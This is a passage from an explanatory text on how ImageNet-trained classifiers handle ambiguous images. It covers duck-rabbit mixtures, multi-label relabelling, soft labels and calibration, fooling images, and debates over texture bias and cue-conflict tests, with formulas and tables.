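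Researchers must also choose which labels to count. When Funke and colleagues repeated the experiment with cropped photographs, they kept the ImageNet classes they considered sensible. Their list differed from the original study's, and they found no suitable label for a picture of an eye. Hu and colleagues did not count ImageNet's "goose" label as a duck. If a classifier gave some of its probability to "goose" for a half-duck, the duck score would fall without any gain in the rabbit score, and the calculation would tilt towards "rabbit". Nobody has shown that this happened, but it could shift the results in the direction that the experiment found.

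More generally, the formula ignores any probability outside the five labels. If a network gives each duck label 0.09 and each rabbit label 0.27, the two animals receive 99% of the probability, and P(rabbit) is 75%. If all five numbers are divided by 100 and the remaining 99% goes to "teapot", P(rabbit) is still 75%, although the network's answer would be "teapot". Hu and colleagues do not report how much probability went to other labels for the mixed pictures, so their results cannot show whether the classifiers divided most of the probability between duck and rabbit or gave most of it to something else. People also had no way to reject both animals, which makes the two tasks more alike but leaves the same uncertainty about people's answers.

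In a control experiment reported in the paper's supplement, Hu and colleagues generated 120 more pictures from the two ends of the series, half from the pure "duck" prompt and half from the pure "rabbit" prompt. Seven classifiers got all 120 right and AlexNet got 119. Trouble telling generated ducks from generated rabbits is therefore unlikely to explain why the classifiers switched early. The average probability of the correct animal was at least 97.9% for every classifier, but this figure comes from the same formula, and Hu and colleagues warn against reading it as confidence over all 1,000 classes. The control also contains no mixtures, for which the classifiers would be most likely to assign probability to other labels.

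### Simulated observers

A classifier always gives the same picture the same label, but to fit the classifiers' curves, Hu and colleagues simulated observers that answered "rabbit" at random with probability P(rabbit). They created 19 observers per classifier, to match the 19 people, and fitted a curve to each one's answers.

Simulating observers makes the classifiers' data look like human data, but the variation has a different source. The nineteen people have different visual systems, while the simulated observers all use the same scores and differ only through random sampling. The confidence interval for ResNet-50's crossing point at a guidance scale of 7.5, from 0.407 to 0.428, therefore covers the randomness that the experimenters added, not how much the result would differ for another ResNet-50 trained from different starting weights.

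Sampling also makes the sharpness of the transition depend on how extreme the probabilities are. Dividing all logits by 2, a divisor known as the temperature, before the softmax leaves their order unchanged but pulls the probabilities closer together, so the simulated observers would answer more variably. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* reports that a higher temperature spread a ResNet-50's sampled answers over more categories and lowered its accuracy. A steeper curve in Hu and colleagues' data may therefore reflect overconfident probabilities as much as a sharper distinction between the animals. Hu and colleagues mention internal noise and lapses of attention as possible reasons for the more gradual human curves.

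### What counts as halfway

Hu and colleagues conclude that human perception may be more aligned with CLIP's embeddings than the classifiers are, because people's judgments switch between duck and rabbit near α = 0.5. But α sets how the image generator mixes the two embeddings, and an equal mix need not produce a picture that is half duck and half rabbit in any other sense.

Other work on the same family of generators gives reason for caution. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, mixed the embeddings of 1,000 random pairs of nouns in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generated ten pictures per pair. At an even mixture, CLIP detected both things together in at least two of the ten pictures for 62% of the pairs. Some pictures fused the two, as with an armoured spider, and others placed them in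 one scene, as with a calf in a cave. Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that some mixtures of a corgi and a duck showed little more than one of the animals, and that changing the seed could change a blend drastically. They see no guarantee that moving between embeddings produces a transition that people would find smooth.

The seed's influence also limits Hu and colleagues' results, because each combination of ratio and guidance scale had only ten pictures. Their confidence intervals account for differences between people or simulated observers, but not for the chance that ten other pictures would have looked more like ducks.

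The order of the crossing points is more reliable than their distance from 0.5, which depends on how the mixtures are labelled. If the team had labelled every mixture with α² instead of α, the pictures and answers would be the same, but at a guidance scale of 7.5 people would cross at 0.230 and ResNet-50 at 0.176. ResNet-50 would still cross first, but both points would be far from the midpoint. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these classifiers switch to "rabbit" earlier than people on these pictures, but gives much weaker support to the claim that people are nearly unbiased.

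*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a method for generating images of digits at the boundary where a network's decision changes. In experiments with 246 people and 116,715 trials, people also disagreed about what these images showed. Images that lie between two categories for a network can thus be ambiguous for people too, which fits the small distance between the crossing points in the duck-rabbit series.

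The cause of that distance is unknown. An asymmetry in the pictures, such as fur that appears early in the series, could contribute, but only if the classifiers give it more weight than people do, since people saw the same pictures. All eight classifiers were trained on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues suspect that training data and objectives matter more than architecture. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it included no classifier trained differently, such as on how often people choose each label for a picture.

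## Photographs with several right labels and pictures with none

A photograph of a desk can show a computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. ImageNet has a class for each of them, so four answers would be correct, but the photograph has only one label. Ambiguity therefore affects ordinary test photographs as well as trick drawings. Other pictures show none of the 1,000 classes, but a standard classifier must still assign one.

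### How many photographs have more than one right label

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The original annotators had only confirmed or rejected one proposed label at a time, and "quill" can seem acceptable for a picture of a feather boa when no other label is offered. Beyer and colleagues therefore let people compare several candidates. These came from six image classifiers, whose combined predictions included 97.1% of the labels that five experts gave to a sample of 256 photographs. The team kept the original label where all the classifiers agreed with it. Each candidate label for the remaining 24,889 photographs went to five crowd workers, who judged whether the object was present. A statistical model then combined their answers, allowing for each worker's error rate.

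This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The other 3,163 had no label, and the team dropped them from the test. Under the new measure, ReaL accuracy, an answer is correct if it matches any of a photograph's labels. ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% on the new ones, so part of its apparent error came from the test. The original ImageNet labels scored 90.0% on the new measure, slightly less than the two best networks.

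In photographs labelled "desktop computer", a network that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but two of the strongest networks matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned biases in the labelling procedure. The label usually came from the search term that found the photograph, and a search for "desktop computer" may return slightly different pictures from a search for "monitor", even if both objects appear in all of them. A network's high confidence in "desktop computer" can therefore predict the original label well even when other labels describe the photograph equally well.

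Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the same photographs and draw boxes around the objects that people notice immediately. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. The share of photographs with several correct labels depends heavily on the labelling procedure. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports only about 16%, using Beyer and colleagues' labels. Volkov and colleagues were still checking their annotations, and their annotators were not experts on animal species.

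The new labels raised the accuracy of conventionally trained classifiers by at most 1.2% and the accuracy of multimodal language models by 5–6%. The conventional classifiers may have gained less because they had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including its errors.

Label errors also carry over into other tests. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, are mislabeled. Volkov and colleagues' annotations cover the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet. For the rest, the estimate relies on judges that miss many wrong labels, and correcting for this raises the total to 44%. When a classifier fails on one of these images, the label may well be wrong.

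### The best prediction when people disagree

People can disagree even about a single object. Suppose that 50 people look at a picture of a distant bird, and 25 of them answer "duck", 15 "goose" and 10 "swan". Let $q_i$ be the share of people who choose label *i*, and $p_i$ the probability that the network gives it. If the training label is the answer of one person picked at random, the expected cross-entropy is

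$$-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i+\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the people, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the people's answers. It can never be negative. Since $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at *x* = 1,

$$\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}\le\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right)=\sum_i p_i-\sum_i q_i\le 0,$$

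where the sums run over the labels that somebody chose. Reversing the sign gives the KL divergence, which is zero only if every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the people's answers, here 50%, 30% and 20%.

Most datasets keep only the majority answer, which for this bird is "duck". That reverses the order of the losses:

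| Prediction (duck / goose / swan) | Loss against all 50 answers | Loss against the label "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 2.31 | 0.02 |

The prediction that best matches the people has the highest loss against the single label, and the most overconfident one has the lowest.

### Why training leads to near-certainty

The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_i-q_i$, the predicted probability minus the target probability. When the targets are the frequencies with which people chose each label, the slope is zero once the prediction matches them. The slope never reaches zero when each picture has only one label, so training keeps widening the gaps between logits.

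Single labels need not cause overconfidence if they vary across similar pictures. If a training set held a thousand nearly identical pictures of distant birds, each labelled by one person, a network that treated them all alike would do best by predicting the frequency of each answer, 50%, 30% and 20%. But a large network can tell the pictures apart and fit each one's label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017) point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. They observed the effect in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its cross-entropy loss on them got worse.

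A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. To measure the gap, Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. The error was 16.53% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, against 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer CNN designed in the 1990s. A 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet had an error of 5.48%. Greater depth and width were associated with worse calibration. But Guo and colleagues found errors of 6% to 8% in some text classifiers that use no convolution, so overconfidence is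 not specific to CNNs.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the temperature *T*, the divisor of the logits, after training:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers keep the network's weights fixed and choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images held back from training. This reduced the calibration error to 1.26% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and to 1.86% for the one on ImageNet. The accuracy doesn't change, because the order of the logits stays the same.

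However, temperature scaling applies the same *T* to every image. If a two-class network scores "duck" 4 higher than "goose" for both an obvious duck and the distant bird, it gives both pictures 98% for "duck", or 88% with *T* = 2. The average confidence may now be right, but the output still does not show which picture people disagree about.

The usual measure of calibration can hide the problem too. If a classifier assigns 100% to "duck" for a hundred pictures whose majority label is "duck", it is perfectly calibrated against those labels, even if nearly half the people chose another label each time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) adjusts a trained network's confidence to match the distribution of annotators' answers. This is a better target for ambiguous images, but the method relies on the network's existing logits, so it cannot distinguish two pictures with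 identical logits.

The same paper cites evidence that vision transformers are better calibrated than CNNs. With any architecture, good calibration on familiar images may not hold when the images change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites experiments from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration got worse as test images became less like the training data. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test that found persistent overconfidence in the vision-language models GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, though both date from 2023.

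### Training on many people's answers

Researchers can give a network information about ambiguity by training it on many people's answers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this with the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as "bird", "cat" and "truck". They asked 2,571 people to sort 200 images each and excluded 14 who failed attention checks. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers for 10,000 images, or about 51 per image.

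They then trained eight CNN designs on these images twice, once with the ordinary labels and once with soft labels, which give the share of people who chose each class. Soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images less similar to the training set, such as gazelles that the network should call "deer". Cross-entropy improved more than accuracy, falling from 2.9 to 1.8 on the less similar images. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong but only slightly less confident when right, which rescaling the outputs with a single temperature would not guarantee.

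Peterson and colleagues also tested whether any kind of soft label would work equally well. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on the 10,000 images, using different kinds of labels. For VGG, an older CNN, cross-entropy against people's answers was 0.54 with ordinary labels and 0.47 with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels. Soft labels shared by all images in a category brought it down to 0.42, and soft labels for each image brought it to 0.34. The details of each picture therefore mattered, in addition to which classes people generally confuse.

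VGG did almost as well, at 0.35, when trained on single labels sampled from the people's answers. This fits the derivation above, in which a randomly chosen answer has the same expected loss as the full distribution. Storing only the majority answer removes the information about how people disagreed. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) examines the choice between soft and sampled labels when the target in both cases is the annotators' distribution.

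*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels, using CIFAR-10H and two text datasets. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence between the networks' predictions and the annotators' answers by 32% on average, with equal or better accuracy on every dataset. The networks' uncertainty about individual examples also correlated 61% more strongly with disagreement among the annotators.

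CIFAR-10H is a limited test of ambiguity. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary, so much of the disagreement probably comes from missing detail rather than from clear pictures with two reasonable readings. Most of the images are also easy to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of them an uncertainty score below 0.1, and finds that the images networks misclassify tend to be more uncertain.

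People can also disagree about a picture that is unambiguous. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) lists other causes of disagreement, including careless answers, a confusing interface and a poor set of categories. A soft label reflects all of these causes. Soft labels are also expensive to collect. At 51 answers per image, ImageNet's training set would need about 65 million, and each person would have to choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten.

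### Pictures of nothing in particular

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced pictures that people could not recognise but that CNNs classified with high confidence. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changed a population of images, ran them through a version of AlexNet, and kept an image whenever it scored higher for some class than any earlier image had.

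The researchers first let the program change individual pixels, starting from random noise. After 20,000 rounds the results looked like television static and the median confidence was 21.59%, but for 45 classes the network classified such an image with at least 99% confidence. They then drew the images with a small formula-generating network, which favours regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes. After 5,000 rounds the median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs.

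Some of these patterns contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". Nguyen and colleagues note that people can often see the connection once they know the label. The program needed only a feature that distinguishes baseballs from the other 999 classes. The researchers attribute the high confidence to the way a classifier divides up all possible images. The region it assigns to "baseball" is far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, so a picture can lie deep inside the region without resembling any of those photographs.

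Softmax makes this worse, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits and always add up to 100%. Take a classifier with two classes and invented logits, and compare softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, which is the sigmoid function:

| Picture | Logits (duck, rabbit) | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duck next to a rabbit | 8, 6 | 88% / 12% | 99.97% / 99.75% |
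| A teapot | −6, −8 | 88% / 12% | 0.25% / 0.03% |

In both cases "duck" leads by 2, so softmax gives the same answer, while the sigmoid can return "both" or "neither".

Beyer and colleagues trained networks with the sigmoid and found a small benefit. After 90 passes through the data, ResNet-50's ReaL accuracy was 82.5% with the usual method and 83.0% with the sigmoid. After 900 passes, it was 81.6% with the usual method and 84.1% with the sigmoid, but for the sigmoid network the team had also removed about 10% of the training photographs because their labels looked wrong. Each training photograph still had only one label, so a monitor counted as absent from a photograph labelled "desktop computer". *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) deals with this by using strong classifiers to add labels to the training photographs, such as "barn" and "fence" for a picture labelled "ox".

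The sigmoid allows low scores for pictures with no right label but does not ensure them, because the network never received such pictures in training. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, with 9,000 examples, and the median confidence for new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Much of this gain came from recognising the drawing method, as the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same method into the new class. With LeNet and handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, and the program kept finding new images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

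### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

An image is ambiguous if people can reasonably give it different labels. Training a network on more photographs will not determine what the distant bird is, for example. An unfamiliar image is unlike the network's training data, even if people can easily tell what it shows. A line drawing of a duck is unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs, but training it on drawings can fix that. The duck-rabbit and the generated mixtures may be both ambiguous and unfamiliar to an ImageNet classifier, so either could explain why it splits its probability evenly between two labels.

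Soft labels help with ambiguity, at least for pictures similar to those that people have labelled. They don't help a classifier recognise unfamiliar pictures, because they only describe how to divide probability among the known classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier would also need an estimate of how probable the picture itself is, so that it could lower its confidence when the picture is unusual. They wrote in 2014 that the models that could supply such an estimate did not scale to images like ImageNet's.

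Another idea is to compare several networks, since they may respond differently to a picture unlike anything in their training data. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three CNNs and ran the evolutionary program against the average. After 4,000 rounds, the program had still found fooling images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

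## A cat with elephant skin and the test for texture bias

In the experiments with fooling images, red stitching on a white background was enough for a CNN to return "baseball". Such a network may depend more on the surfaces of objects than on their form. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine the form of one object with the surface of another. The best known shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including every kind of cat. For the unaltered photograph of the cat, the network's top answer was "tabby cat", at 71.1%.

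### Style transfer

A picture that joins the shape of one object class with the texture of another is a cue-conflict image. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs by style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. A program passes two pictures, here the cat and a close-up of elephant skin, through a trained CNN. From the cat it stores the feature maps of a deep layer, which still show roughly where things are. From the skin it stores Gram matrices, whose entry for two feature maps *i* and *j* is

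$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the value of map *i* at position *k*. Suppose that a map for wrinkles has the values 3, 0, 2, 0 at four positions, and a map for grey has 1, 0, 1, 0. The entry is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. If the positions change places in the same way in both maps, it is still 5. A Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where. The program then alters the pixels of a third picture, step by step, until its deep feature maps resemble the cat's and its Gram matrices resemble the skin's.

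The source pictures came from 16 everyday categories: five animals (bears, birds, cats, dogs and elephants), five vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and six household objects (bottles, chairs, clocks, knives, ovens and keyboards). Each category had ten photographs of an object on a white background and three textures. An animal's texture was its fur or skin. For a man-made object such as a bottle, it was a picture of many bottles side by side. Geirhos and colleagues kept only source pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so that errors on the mixtures could not come from sources the networks already misclassified. They made five mixtures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

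The team also tried a simpler test with silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse on them than people did. But the style of these images was also unfamiliar to the networks, so the missing texture may not explain their errors. Cue-conflict images are closer in style to photographs.

### People and networks on the same pictures

Ten people classified the mixtures in a dark cabin. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds (the paper's main text gives 300, but only 200 fits the total length of a trial). A noise pattern followed to limit feedback processing, which an ordinary CNN lacks. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. In the instructions, the team told them that there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture. The team mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

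The score counts only the answers that name one of the two source categories:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%, so all four CNNs classified images by texture more often than by shape. The formula is still in use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, applies it to each category separately and reports the median.

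Geirhos and colleagues repeated the human experiment with different instructions. Telling people to ignore the texture hardly changed their answers. Another group, told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, still had a substantial shape bias. Deeper, wider and more compact CNNs than the original four also favoured texture, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

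### Training on painted photographs

To test whether a CNN could learn to use shape instead, the team built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline but may have the brushwork of a landscape, so texture no longer helps to predict the label. This makes the task much harder for a network limited to small details. A BagNet with receptive fields of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet.

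An ordinary ResNet-50 had 16.4% top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet. The same design reached 79.0% after training on that dataset, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both datasets, followed by another round on ordinary photographs, raised this to 76.7%. A lasting shape bias can't explain that last gain, because Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured this final network's shape bias at 22.9%, almost the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's 22.2%.

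Even so, the evidence for texture bias was good. Local detail is enough to label most ImageNet photographs, so a network can reach a low training loss without making much use of an object's outline. The same network design learns to classify by shape when texture is useless, so convolution does not prevent it. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from the training data. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Nicholas Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of CNNs without style transfer, by testing them on objects with altered surfaces and outlines.

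### Cropping and other training choices

During training on ImageNet, the program usually cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and resizes it to the standard size. A small crop from a picture of a dog may contain only fur, with most of the outline gone, but the texture is intact and the label is still "dog".

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the random crops with central ones. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. Random cropping therefore accounts for part of the bias, but all four networks compared still favoured texture with central crops. They were also less accurate on ImageNet than with random crops. Changing the look of the training photographs had a larger effect. In the table, each row adds a change to those above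 it. The second and third columns give the share of cue-conflict images for which ResNet-50 returned the shape category and the texture category.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape | Texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
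| Alterations to 75% of photographs, not 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| 270 passes through the data, not 90 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network was never trained on painted images, but it classified by shape more often than by texture. It also identified the correct shape more than three times as often as the standard network, so its score did not rise merely because it got worse at recognizing textures. However, it was 5.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

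Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on ambiguous pictures, once with the shape as the correct label and once with the texture. The fairest test used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, so both cues are letters and differ only in scale. The two networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large one.

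The later layers of ImageNet-trained networks contained more information about shape than the final answers reflected. A network that labels the elephant-skinned cat an elephant may therefore still have some information about the cat's shape but give it too little weight.

Texture bias persisted in later designs. Kim and colleagues tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including six that use attention. Only the CNN InceptionV3 classified images by shape more often than by texture, with a shape bias of 56% when all ImageNet labels counted as possible answers. The six networks with attention scored between 21% and 34%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own cue-conflict data, where a pre-trained ViT-B/16 had the highest shape accuracy of the networks compared, at only 33.78%.

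### Objections to the pictures

Critics have objected to both the test's pictures and its score. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture images also contain shapes. In one image, a boat has the "texture" of chairs, and parts of chairs are visible in it. Gram matrices discard the position of a feature, but a feature in a deep layer can cover an area large enough to hold the back of a chair. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to these contours. Geirhos and colleagues knew that a texture can contain small shapes, and their definition allows it. But with bottles, clocks and chairs among the categories, the test cannot cleanly separate shape from texture. Kim and colleagues found further evidence that shape information leaks into the textures. The categories whose textures networks classified well tended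 to be those whose outlines or edges they also classified well.

Burgert and colleagues' objection to the background is also serious. Style transfer covers the white area around the object too, so the elephant skin fills the whole frame while the cat fills only part of it. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all 49 positions, which favours a cue that is present everywhere. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control without textured backgrounds, in which they filled black silhouettes with a texture and left the rest white. People again favoured shape. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker than before, even though filled silhouettes lack inner contours such as eyes, which should make shape harder to use. At least some of the original gap may therefore come from the background, though the two sets of pictures also differ in other ways.

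The way people gave their answers may have biased them toward shape. They clicked on icons, which were silhouettes of the 16 objects. Burgert and colleagues argue that someone who was unsure could have matched the outline in the picture to an outline on the screen. The experiments with other instructions do not settle this, because they used the same icons. The icons alone seem unlikely to have produced a shape bias of 95.9%, but nobody has repeated the original experiment with written category names to find out how much the icons contributed.

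There is also some doubt about whether people could identify the textures at all. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. They got 78% of the shapes right and 42% of the textures. To measure how well people agreed with each other, the team used Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where *P* is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of people and $P_e$ the rate that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have answered "cat" in the original experiment partly because the cat was the only thing they could make out. That would also explain why they did so badly when told to click on the texture.

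### Objections to the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network is right. In Kim and colleagues' example, one network identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures, and another identifies 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second identifies ten times as many of each. A network's shape bias can also rise simply because it gets worse at textures, with no improvement on shapes. The larger table above avoids this problem because Hermann and colleagues report the two shares separately.

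The choice of labels also affects the result. As with the mixtures of duck and rabbit, a test limited to certain labels leaves out a network's first answer if it is not among them. When Kim and colleagues allowed all labels, the CNNs' first answer matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The shape bias therefore describes only about a quarter of the answers, since the rest matched neither.

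This is a good reason to distrust small differences between networks, but the preference for texture remains. Allowing all labels lowered ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 19%, slightly further from the human result. On average, the CNNs still gave texture answers about five times as often as shape answers.

### Shape and texture tested separately

Kim and colleagues' replacement for the test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 source photographs from 20 groups of ImageNet classes. Ten groups, such as hourglasses and clocks, are easy to recognize by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, by texture. To make a shape picture, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87%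 of the textures, and agreed far more than on the cue-conflict images (kappa 0.98 and 0.80).

The score uses every ImageNet label and gives partial credit. If the correct label for picture *i* is in place $r_i$ on the network's list, its sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}.$$

A network that ranks the correct label first for one picture, second for another and hundredth for a third has a sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Shape and texture have separate scores, so a network can do well or badly at both. The results below, from Kim and colleagues, include both scores and the old shape bias, with all labels allowed. Swin-B is a transformer that limits attention to small windows and shifts them between layers, and CMT-B combines attention with convolution.

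| Network | Shape bias (cue conflict) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 19% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 26% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| InceptionV3 | 56% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B | 34% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 24% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | 33% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

ResNet-50 strongly favours texture on the cue-conflict images, but in this test it is about equally sensitive to shape and texture. Swin-B has a lower shape bias than ViT-B even though it is more sensitive to shape. This is because shape bias is a ratio, and Swin-B is also more sensitive to texture. The CNNs with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape.

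The networks with attention all have higher shape sensitivity than the CNNs in the table, but they were also trained on more heavily altered images. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two groups directly. In their own results, a ResNet-50 trained for 800 passes on blended and altered photographs reached 0.85 for shape and 0.68 for texture, both higher than ViT-B's scores. Much of the apparent advantage of transformers could therefore come from training.

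Adversarial training, which trains a network on images that a program has altered slightly to cause errors, gives the clearest example of a misleading ratio. In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, it raised ResNet-50's shape bias on cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%, but shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.51. The higher shape bias makes the network look far more like a person, even though its sensitivity scores indicate that it became worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

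REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. It presents each cue in a separate picture, so it measures what a network can do with shape or texture alone, not which one it follows when the two conflict. The shapes and textures also come from different classes, so the comparison between a score of 0.56 for clocks and hourglasses and 0.57 for strawberries and coral depends on how hard those classes are. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive classes, most of the expected effects of training disappeared. White contours on black are also unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, which is why Geirhos and colleagues had used style transfer. CNNs nevertheless named 46% of the shapes correctly on average.

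### What remains of the claim

Geirhos's group does not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms. The closest thing to a defence is *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict from the cue it needs to classify ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues had removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Jiang and colleagues object that a larger loss of accuracy may only mean that one alteration damaged the picture more than the other did.

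They therefore measured the damage separately, using simple image statistics that do not come from the networks under test. For each alteration they calculated *J*, the spread between the averages of the 16 categories divided by the spread within the categories, and compared it with the value for unaltered photographs:

$$\text{damage}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

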